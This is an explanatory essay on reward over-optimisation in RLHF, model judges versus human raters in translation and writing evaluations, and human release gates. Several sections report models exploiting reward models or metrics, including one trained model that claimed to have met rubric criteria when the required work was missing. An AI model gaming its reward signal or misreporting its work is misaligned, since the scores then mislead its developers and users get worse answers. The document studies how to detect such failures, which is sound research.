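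Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model would keep rewarding length after extra words had stopped helping. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured the effect by comparing answers produced during training with the original model's answers, again using a gold model as the truth. The reward model picked the better answer 75.9% of the time when the new answers used only word choices that its training data supported, but 58.1% of the time when they went outside that data. Such unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

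Better reward models postpone the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Penalizing drift did not improve the gold score at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Developers are therefore left mainly with choosing when to stop, and they cannot identify the right moment from the proxy score. They cannot calculate it from the formulas without first collecting gold scores to estimate α and β, which in a real project means asking people.

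Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons. If the coefficients stay the same from round to round, dividing the training into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Bai and colleagues compared assistants trained on two datasets of equal size, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one whose data included comparisons of its recent versions. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three.

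Some methods use no reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in these methods in 2024, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). *RePO* (2025), which introduces a method of this type, also reports a rise and fall, with GPT-4 as the judge. Discarding some of the training pairs improved the model, and discarding too many made it worse.

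The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, so the shape of the curves is more likely to apply to newer models than the specific values are. Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may no longer hold once models can actively manipulate the proxy.

### Another model as the check

Bai and colleagues called asking people "slow and expensive", so they also tried a cheaper safeguard. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One reward model supplied the training signal, and the other was used only to score the results. They did this with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

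Early in training, the reward model used for training and the one held out gave very similar scores. Later, the held-out model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The gap is good evidence that the assistant had begun to exploit peculiarities of the reward model it was trained against, and measuring it requires no extra human judgments.

Comparing the two reward models can't reveal a fault they share, as Bai and colleagues point out. Both halves of the training data came from the same crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied some 80% of the data in the first phase, so the two models would have learned the same preferences.

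The gold model in the experiments of Gao and colleagues has a similar weakness. They list as a limitation that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. They also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. (Human raters have a version of this problem too, since training on their approval can make wrong answers more convincing.)

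In *AlpacaFarm*, the decline disappeared when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the preferences in place of people. This simulation also ranked best-of-n with 1,024 answers far above reinforcement learning, in strong disagreement with the human results. Dubois and colleagues had to use several simulated annotators and add random noise to their choices to reproduce the decline. They suspect that real annotators' inconsistency produces a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. A simulated judge that is more consistent than people can therefore make training look safer than it is.

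Simulation has nevertheless become the norm. Dai and colleagues say that most studies of over-optimisation use a gold model in place of human labels and human evaluation because of the cost. Papers from 2026 on training with rubrics, where a model judge marks each answer against a list of criteria, mostly do the same:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another family of models. It treats a widening gap as a sign of exploitation, while stating that the stronger judge is not ground truth.
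- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a large judge out of training and has it compare the trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. This is the comparison a gate makes, with a model in the rater's seat.
- *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a trained model increasingly claimed to have met the rubric when the derivation or explanation it was supposed to give was missing, and that the judge could still award high marks. A second marking removed credit wherever the judge could not quote real supporting text.

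*Rubric Dropout* justifies using two judges by arguing that a fixed bias in either one moves its whole curve up or down and can't create a gap. This is true of a fixed bias, but if both judges slightly favor headings and training produces more headings every week, both curves will climb. The stricter marking in *OPD Before RL* works only on tricks that someone has already noticed. Such checks are worth running, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that developers must still evaluate the final system with held-out human judgments.

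### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models that score well on automated tests produce language models that people like. People who had no part in the training judged the language models. The study's benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

A research team had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine well-regarded reward models scored all the answers. For each reward model, the team paired its highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, and trained a copy of Llama to favour the higher-scoring answer. The nine copies differed only in which reward model chose their training pairs. The team then put them on Chatbot Arena alongside unmodified Llama models, where visitors cast 12,190 blind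 votes over six days.

The last column converts the difference in Arena score into a win rate against the unmodified model, using the standard formula for such ratings.

| Reward model used | Arena score (95% interval) | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 55.4% |
| Athene 8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 54.4% |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 (1194–1212) | 53.7% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 53.2% |
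| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 51.6% |
| None (unmodified Llama 3.1 8B) | 1178 (1168–1187) | 50% |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 49.7% |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49.3% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49.3% |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 (1163–1180) | 49.1% |

Four of the nine reward models produced no gain that visitors could detect. The largest reward model came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version did clearly better than its 20-billion-parameter one. The results don't show that the bottom four made Llama worse, because their intervals overlap heavily with the unmodified model's. A gate would need about 21,000 independent comparisons to detect a true win rate of 49.1% with 80% power. These four would very probably fail under the improvement rule but nearly always pass under the harm rule with a test of ordinary size.

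Among these top models, a higher score on RewardBench, the automated benchmark that developers had been using to choose reward models, went with a lower standing among voters. Frick and colleagues got much better results with a simpler measure, the share of real human choices that a reward model predicts correctly. Its correlation with the final ranking was about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by the categories of prompt where it was weakest, perhaps because training exploits a reward model's weaknesses.

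That result is encouraging for automated scores, but it has limits. A correlation across nine models is a rough estimate, and both the test choices and the final votes came from visitors to the same website. The experiment also used only one base model and trained each copy for one fixed amount, so it can't show a rise followed by a fall. Frick and colleagues add that their training method uses a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones and may be more prone to over-optimisation.

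### Human checks in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers do include human evaluations, but on a much smaller scale. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* comes closest to a release gate because it compared a trained model with its own starting point. In that 150-pair comparison, human annotators saw far less improvement than model judges did.

*CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates educational pages and uses a model judge's scores as both its training signal and its benchmark. The team had people rate 128 pages, half from a small model before reinforcement learning and half from a large one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the automated reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25. A generous judge need not harm training, which depends more on the order of the scores than on their level, but 0.54 would be a badly misleading measure of the pages' quality.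 The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose between versions of the judge's instructions, which is sensible but means that the same measure can't serve as an independent test of the judge.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied image generators in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, so their results bear on language models only by analogy. They trained a generator on pairs of images chosen for how accurately they reproduced written text. With an existing training method and the generator's usual settings, the text accuracy score rose from 0.59 to 0.70, while a score that predicts human preference fell from 8.68 to 6.83. Their own method raised both scores. In a human comparison on 30 prompts, people generally preferred that method's images for visual quality, which was broadly consistent with the predicted preference score.

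If each of the thirty prompts gave one independent comparison, a gate of that size under the harm rule would reliably stop only candidates with a true win rate of about 28% or less. It could confirm that a generator had started producing visibly broken pictures, but not distinguish a slightly worse candidate from an equal one.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues followed a single model through training and asked people about each stage. None of these more recent human checks does that, and none of the experiments, old or new, compares developers who use a human gate with developers who don't. The experiments show that scores can rise while human preference falls, which is the failure a gate is meant to catch, but not how often this happens to a competent team that already watches several automated scores.

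How useful a gate is depends heavily on how often scores rise while human preference falls. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates using 617 comparisons each under the harm rule. If 5 candidates have a true win rate of 45% and the other 95 equal the baseline, the gate will stop about 4 of the bad ones and about 5 of the others, so more than half of the rejections will be mistakes. If 50 are bad, it will stop about 40 of them and only 2 or 3 of the others. A developer could estimate its own rate by running the test for a year without acting on the results, though some users would get worse models in the meantime.

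## Translation contests ranked first by metrics and then by people

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest that tests automated scores against human ones on a much larger scale. Companies and research groups translate new documents. Up to 2025, automated metrics ranked all the entries and helped decide which ones people would assess, and human scores then set the official order. Entrants could train against any metric, but not against the official human scores, because nobody had yet rated the new translations. The contest therefore resembles a release gate, except that it ranks systems from different developers and can't stop a release.

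In most language pairs, raters use a method called Error Span Annotation. They mark each stretch of text that contains an error, label the error minor or major, and score the translation from 0 to 100.

WMT (2026) announced that the 2026 contest would drop the preliminary ranking by metrics and that people would assess every entry except obviously broken ones. The human ratings, which came out before the November conference in Budapest, include a direct test of what happens when a metric chooses the translations.

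### Choosing among 26 translations in 2026

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) created reference translations, which some metrics use as model answers, for language pairs that had none. Seven language models translated the contest's 3,277 documents under various prompts, producing up to 26 versions of each. A program then picked one version per document, mainly by its score on MetricX, a Google model that predicts how many errors a person would find (0 is best and 25 worst). This is best-of-n sampling, as in the reward-model experiments, but with several models supplying the translations.

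The team had checked MetricX against the human ratings from 2025. Its ranking of systems matched people's ranking better than those of two rival metrics did, but none matched it closely. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for MetricX and 0.17 and 0.12 for the others.

One fault came to light before anyone rated the translations. An early version of the program, which combined two metrics, chose 145 documents in the wrong language. Many were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task called for Kazakh or Belarusian, and some had the best score of all the versions available. The team added a penalty for any version that a language-identification program assigned to the wrong language:

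adjusted score = z − 3p

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a version's MetricX result is better than the average for that document, and p is the identifier's confidence in its label, from 0 to 1. The penalty removed all the choices in the wrong language and barely affected the average MetricX score.

The team then entered its selection in the contest, and the human ratings revealed a second fault. The table compares the selection's average human scores by segment (usually a paragraph or similar unit) with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a separate entry, on the same segments.

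| Source of the chosen translation | Segments | Chosen translations | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| One of five open models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 |

Gemini's score was nearly the same in both groups, so the second group of documents was no harder to translate. Overall, raters scored the selection about 7 points below Gemini and 4 below GPT-5.5, although both models had supplied translations to choose from. MetricX had ranked the selection above both, with an average error score of 4.0 compared with 4.5 for the better of the two models.

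Two open translation models, TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5, caused most of the loss in quality. TranslateGemma had the best MetricX score of all seven models, but human raters gave the documents chosen from it an average of 54.1. Those from HY-MT1.5 averaged 52.8, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for Gemini.

There are at least two possible reasons. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the models on the same families of metrics that later chose between them. If so, MetricX was partly rewarding models for having been tuned to metrics like it. The second is that the two models ran with their own short prompts, which left out the contest's instructions on matters such as tone and terminology, and the contest counts a missed instruction as an error. For spoken material, raters also judged the translation against the original video, while the metric had only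 an automatic transcript. On these documents, the selection trailed by about 24 points where it had used an open model. Raters in a release gate have the same advantage over an automated score if they can see everything the user would see.

The selection's rank also depended on how the ratings were averaged. It came thirteenth of 44 systems when every segment counted equally, but twentieth when every document did. Each spoken document is a single segment, so speech made up 20% of the segments and 66% of the documents. A developer running a gate should set the averaging method and the pass mark before the round begins, or they will have two results to choose from.

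### The rankings of 2025 and 2024

The 2025 contest, a year earlier, produced the best-known disagreement between metrics and people. It evaluated 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers collected the rest from general-purpose language models and online translation services. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained with reinforcement learning against two automated metrics, came first in the metric ranking for all but one language pair. People scored it considerably lower than the leading systems, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top human-rated group in 14 of the 16 pairs.

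Shy-hunyuan-MT fell well down the ranking for translation from English into Japanese and Estonian, but stayed in the top group for English into Korean. The Korean raters used a different scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, so the rating method may explain some of that difference.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had already warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking, a form of best-of-n sampling. In 2024, for example, Unbabel-Tower70B chose its outputs with a metric that also counted towards that year's automatic ranking. For both Unbabel-Tower70B and Shy-hunyuan-MT, a high score on the metric that shaped the output, or on a closely related metric, is weak evidence of quality.

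Shy-hunyuan-MT may well have translated better after reinforcement learning on metrics than before, but raters would have to compare the two versions to find out. It was the strongest entry in a category that limited what entrants could use, and it reached the top human-rated group in 10 language pairs. Entries also differ in size, training data and prompting, and the organisers offer metric training only as a possible cause of the gap.

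Egyptian Arabic was added to the contest in 2025. The task asked for the Arabic that Egyptians speak, but systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers and official documents. Such a translation can be accurate and grammatical and still sound absurd in a chat between friends. This error is harder to detect than Russian text in place of Kazakh, because a language identifier that labels both varieties "Arabic" would miss it.

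### Model judges do better, up to a point

Many entrants have since stopped trusting the older metrics. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) says that two of the main ones, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead.

Metrics did better in the official 2026 figures, reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), at least at ranking whole systems. On a measure of agreement with people about which of two systems is better, where 1 is perfect, xCOMET scored 0.82 and a Gemini 3.6 Flash judge scored 0.92. chrF, an old metric that just counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference, scored 0.89. It may have held up because developers seldom train against it, though these figures can't show whether that is the reason. On individual segments, a different measure of agreement gave 0.54 for xCOMET, 0.60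 for chrF and 0.74 for the Gemini judge.

High agreement on whole systems is easier to reach than it looks, because a contest with dozens of entries contains many pairs that differ widely in quality. A release gate compares two models that are probably close in quality. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to that comparison in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They took about 200 English texts for each of two target languages, Chinese and Russian, with eight translations of each text from the 2025 contest. They then tested how often metrics and GPT-5.4 picked the translation people had scored highest. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For Chinese, the older metrics were right 14% to 18% of the time, and GPT-5.4, comparing the translations two at a time, was right 20% to 22% of the time. For Russian, GPT-5.4 reached about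 36% with the same method, while none of the metrics with a reported figure exceeded 18%.

A strong model judge is therefore an improvement, and training or selecting with one can still produce translations that people rate well. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the translations for their 2026 entry. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained partly with a reward from a model judge. Both entries were among the six strong ones that Kanojia and colleagues used for comparison, and on those segments people scored Lumen about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the contest's best evidence against a simple rule that optimising for an automated score loses human approval.

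Model judges can still rank translations differently from people. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports how one automated judge ranked the entries before the human scores were known. Machine translations that a person had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. Translations that people had written from scratch were in the middle of the table, at 13.3. The paper notes that only human judgments could show whether this reflected real quality or a bias in the judge. In the human ratings, translation from scratch came first, and corrected machine translation came eighth or second, depending on the method of averaging. The comparison is rough, because raters saw human translations in only some language pairs and didn't score every system on the same documents. Raters also don't always favour human translations, which reached the top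 group in only six of 15 language pairs in 2025.

A single person's judgment is also unreliable. The Tencent team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. Translation experts revised and averaged the ten sets of scores to create a standard, and the team compared each annotator's preferences with it. The annotators agreed with the standard 54.7% of the time on average. Tencent's model judge agreed with it 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. The contest's human ranking is more trustworthy than one person's judgment because it averages many judgments, and 383 people contributed to the ratings of Kanojia and colleagues' entry alone.

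Those people were also answering a narrower question than a release gate needs to answer. Raters of translations mostly look for places where the translation disagrees with its source text or the wording is wrong. Suppose two translations of a letter are both free of errors, but one is stiff and the other sounds like the person who wrote it. Both could score close to 100, although almost anyone would rather receive the second. A request such as Pete's card to his neighbour has no source text to check against, and the user cares mostly about whether the writing is stiff or sounds like them.

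## How people and model judges compare formulaic prose

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and a model judge chose between stories from closely matched models. The researchers gave the same 20 premises to four models. Two were GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering. GPT-5 wrote one set of stories at its automatic setting and another at high reasoning effort. The other two were DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model and differ mainly in R1's extra training in reasoning. Seven students of English and psychology read each of the resulting 60 pairs blind and chose a story for each of five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then one overall.

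The judge was an ensemble of open models that scored each story from 1 to 5 on the five qualities. The story with the higher average counted as the judge's preference. The team had tuned the judge on an older collection of 97 rated stories, where its scores had a correlation of 0.644 with people's.

| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
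| GPT-5 (automatic) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

Agreement between the judge and readers averaged 64.9%. The judge nearly always chose the reasoning model, so it agreed with readers mostly where they also favored that model. On overall preference between the DeepSeek models, agreement was only 30%.

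If V3 had been the baseline and R1 the candidate, the readers' result (95% interval 27.4% to 57.5%) would have passed R1 under the harm rule but failed it under a 5-point margin rule. The judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 comparisons, which would have passed it under any rule.

Any two readers chose the same story overall just 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. That rate is compatible with a real preference, because if every reader has a 60% chance of preferring GPT-5's story, two readers will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A gate can measure such a preference by averaging enough votes. The students also seem to have taken the task seriously, since they kept a steady pace and all seven chose the same story on three pairs.

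Sentence length explains part of the judge's behaviour. It gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1's and V3's sentences are nearly the same length, and the judge still scored R1's stories higher. Most of the models in the ensemble were fairly old, and they scored stories one at a time, so a current model comparing two stories directly might do better.

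### Where judges do match people

Other studies report better results for model judges. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used GPT-5-nano to judge answers to questions about engineering and cooking. Its judgments matched people's 62% to 80% of the time, while people agreed with each other 69% to 77% of the time. The check used only 60 items from each subject, so each percentage could easily be off by ten points. It also didn't cover the paper's summarisation task.

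*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 model judges with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.801 between pairs of people, and 27 of the model judges reached the study's top tier. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), crowd raters preferred human-written summaries to those of five recent models in 66% to 90% of comparisons. When the same models acted as judges, without judging their own work, they preferred the human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons.

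In these cases people largely agreed among themselves, or one side was clearly better. Neither is true of two good stories from similar models. Marketing copy seems to be more like the stories. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that model judges' rankings of models usually correlated at 0.35 or less with human panels' rankings, and that changing the judge often changed the order of the models.

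### Why agreement doesn't settle the ranking

A developer wants to know which of two checkpoints people prefer, and a judge's agreement rate on single pairs doesn't answer that. Let p be the candidate's win rate with people. Let x be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the baseline but the judge picks the candidate, and y the share in which the judge makes the opposite mistake. Leaving out ties:

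agreement = 1 − x − y

judge's win rate = p + x − y

A model judge's agreement with people depends on its total number of mistakes, but whether it ranks two models correctly depends on how far mistakes in one direction outnumber those in the other. If a candidate's true win rate is 45%, a judge that contradicts people on a random 30% of pairs will turn 16.5% of all pairs from losses into wins and 13.5% from wins into losses, giving the candidate a win rate of 48%. The candidate still loses, but the developer needs about 3,860 comparisons to detect the loss reliably, compared with 617 using human judges. Another judge contradicts people on only 10% of pairs, but always in the candidate's favour, so it gives the candidate 55% and picks the wrong winner however many verdicts the developer collects.

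Mistakes that mostly favour one model are especially dangerous in a release decision. If training has pushed the candidate towards what model judges reward, the judges' mistakes will tend to favour the candidate.

Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured both quantities on the same data. Five judges re-evaluated the answers behind 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes between nine models, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. Voters had a statistically clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. The last column shows how many of those pairs the judge called correctly, called wrongly or left undecided.

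| Judge | Kappa with voters | Rank correlation with voters | Right / wrong / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 / 2 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 / 2 / 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 / 7 / 9 |

Although its kappa of 0.27 is poor, Haiku ranked the models almost as voters did. On 22 of the 23 pairs, 25 Haiku verdicts were enough to identify the voters' favourite reliably. Even 100 verdicts from GPT-6 Luna were not enough on most pairs, possibly because it ran with its reasoning turned off. The two larger Claude models matched voters less well than Haiku did, perhaps because they gave more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but Han and Kim did not test this explanation.

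These results overstate how well the good judges would compare checkpoints, because voters had preferred one model by at least 60 to 40 in all 23 pairs, and a candidate is seldom that far from its baseline. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested a closer match to that situation by having judges compare answers from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges contradicted themselves roughly three times as often as they did on answers from six models of very different ability. Even the best judges changed their verdict in nearly a quarter of the hard cases when the answers were swapped. People were no more consistent, with about a third of their verdicts on complex tasks inconsistent. Randomizing the order of answers mostly cancels out such reversals, but it doesn't correct for a shared preference for one model's style.

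Adding judges from other companies only partly solves the problem. Han and Kim found that the two best judges each made one mistake, and it was the same one, so comparing their answers could not reveal it. They also cite an analysis in which twelve models judged recent Arena votes. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. A single voter can have unusual taste, so this doesn't prove the twelve models wrong, but their agreement is a weak basis for replacing a panel of people.

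### Expert and general readers

People also differ, sometimes in a consistent direction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, along with some examples. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works.

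Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, unlabelled and in random order, and chose which was the better imitation and which was the better piece of writing. The 28 expert readers had creative-writing degrees and had written passages themselves, but none judged their own. The 516 general readers had been to college. The table converts the paper's odds ratios into win rates for the AI passages.

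| AI passages | Experts, style | Experts, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| From fine-tuned models | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

(The odds ratios look more dramatic. The experts' 8.16 for the style of the fine-tuned models sounds like eight readers to one, but it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it comes to 74%.)

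General readers preferred the quality of prompted models' writing, but experts rejected it nearly three times out of four. A release gate that relied on general readers would therefore have passed writing that experts usually rejected. Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference and strengthened the general readers'. Its effect varied by author, from a 14-point loss in the AI's share of quality votes to a 46-point gain, compared with prompting.

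Formulaic writing seems to partly explain the experts' choices. A program that detects AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts chose a prompted passage less often the more strongly the program flagged it, while general readers' choices hardly varied with the program's rating. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and the experts' choices. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer made a measurable difference.

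Fine-tuning need not make prose formulaic, but the models Chakrabarty and colleagues studied learned from one author's books and were not trained to maximize a score. Release teams worry about training that rewards answers for scoring well with a reward model or judge, which the study did not test. It also did not compare two versions of a model, so its figures can't show whether a new version would pass a release gate.

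These results show that the choice of raters can decide the outcome. If most users of a writing assistant resemble the general readers, a developer has reason to count those readers' preferences. But the general readers agreed little with each other (kappa of about 0.1 on the prompted passages, compared with 0.41 to 0.58 for experts), and raters' experience with AI text may change what they notice.

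Blinding is important in these comparisons because judges may change their criteria once they know which passage a model wrote. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that when writers learned they had preferred the AI's prose, many began to locate the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. Process and intention may explain why literature matters, but the writers had been asked to judge which passage was better.

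### What one pair of answers hides

Readers can spot a cliché in a single passage because they have met it before in other people's writing. A model's own verbal habits are harder to see. If an assistant opens with "What a thoughtful question!", one user may find that pleasant. The opening becomes a fault in the responses as a whole only when the assistant uses it for everyone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) also states that identifying a tic takes repeated observations.

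Suppose 60% of a candidate's answers share an opening. A rater who reads one answer sees no repetition, whatever the opening. If a rater reads k answers, drawn independently, and a share f of all answers has the opening, the chance of meeting it at least twice is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ − k f (1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹

For ten answers and f = 0.6, that is 1 − 0.0001 − 0.0016, or 99.8%.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that a typical model began 2.7% to 4.4% of its stories with its most common four-word opening, while the most repetitive model did so in 22%. At 22%, a reader of ten stories would have about a 68% chance of seeing that opening at least twice. At 4.4%, the chance would be only about 7%, so ten stories are usually too few to reveal a mild habit.

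Looser patterns can be much more common. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that models began 58% to 84% of their research paper introductions with a claim that the topic is important, compared with 46% for human authors. Even at the human rate, a reader of ten introductions would see the pattern at least twice 98% of the time. Repetition alone therefore doesn't prove a fault, and a rater needs something to compare it with.

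An ordinary gate gives raters some chance to notice that a model's answers are formulaic. A person who judges 60 pairs reads 60 answers from the candidate and 60 from the baseline, mixed together without labels and on different subjects. They may sense repetition without knowing which model it comes from. Spreading the work over many raters makes the statistics more reliable but gives each rater fewer chances to notice repetition.

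The people who suffer from the repetition may not be the users. An applicant who asks for a cover letter sees one good letter, while an employer who receives forty of them notices the formula. None of the gate's raters judges the letters from the employer's position.

Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers written by a larger model. With GPT-5-nano as the judge, the best result was an 83% win rate against human-written news summaries. But when the team sampled 16 summaries of each article, they found that this training had made the models' output markedly less varied. The win rate could not reflect that loss of variety because each comparison used only one of a model's summaries.

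### Comparing batches of answers

Raters can take repetition into account if they compare batches of answers. The developer draws ten prompts, collects both models' answers and shows a rater the two unlabelled sets of ten in random order. The rater casts one vote for the set they would rather have received. The prompts should normally differ, as a user's requests do over a few weeks. Using ten answers to one prompt would instead test the sameness that the employer sees.

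Judging answers in batches makes each vote slower. With 200-word answers and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a vote on a batch of ten pairs takes nearly 17 minutes, compared with less than two for a single pair. In theory, the total amount of reading need not increase much. Suppose the candidate wins 45% of single pairs, the gap in appeal follows a bell curve across pairs, and a rater can add up ten gaps perfectly. The candidate would then win only about 35% of batches, and 63 votes would be enough to detect that. Those votes require reading 1,260 answers, about the same as the 1,234 in a test of 617 single pairs.

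No rater can do that, because people forget the third answer by the time they reach the eighteenth, start to skim, or let one very bad answer decide the vote. The calculation also shows that a candidate can do worse on batches than on single pairs without repeating itself, because small differences add up. To find out whether repetition is the cause, the developer could have other raters judge the same answers in single pairs and check whether the batch result is worse than expected from those votes.

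Batches can also exaggerate the problem of repetition. Users read answers days apart, and someone who asks one question a month may never notice a habit that is obvious in a batch of ten. Asking raters to look for repetition would increase the exaggeration. A batch of ten also gives raters who use the current product more chances to recognise its answers, which weakens the blinding.

The most serious limit of both kinds of comparison is that they measure differences, so they can't catch a habit that the candidate and baseline share. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese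 model, wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that 0.8 is a low threshold. Between 20% and 32% of answers that expressed different ideas about the same prompt also exceeded it. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but nobody had collected human answers to show how much is normal. Still, in their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time involved a river. If a candidate model and its baseline both use river metaphors at that rate, both answers will contain one in about 65% of pairs, and the rater cannot vote against both.

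Finding repetition across many answers calls for counting rather than voting. A program can list the most common openings and phrases in a few thousand answers and compare them with human writing of the same kind. This costs almost nothing, but it finds only the kinds of repetition that somebody thought to count. Suppressing one habit may also strengthen another. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that when the name Elara was banned, Hemlock became more common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompt changes reliably made answers more varied, so a developer who finds a habit by counting may not need to retrain the model.

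### Which formulas people mind

A count can't show whether people mind. "Once upon a time" is a formula, and so is a recipe's list of ingredients.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts in writing, language technology and related fields what they meant by "slop", the popular word for poor AI-generated text. Professional copy-editors then marked the faults in news articles and in short answers to search questions, and said whether each text was slop overall. In the articles, irrelevance, padding, incoherence, an unsuitable tone and bias were associated with the slop label. In the short answers, the strongest signs of slop were factual errors and poor structure, which included repetition and stock templates. Whether editors object to templates therefore depends on what the text is for.

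The three editors who did most of the marking usually highlighted the same passages, with 64% to 80% of their selections overlapping, but they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.11. They gave that verdict before marking the faults, and they judged each text on its own rather than against another. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini also had kappas close to zero with the editors, and they called only 3% to 8% of texts slop, while people called about a third slop. A developer who uses a model judge to filter out slop will therefore probably miss most of what editors object to.

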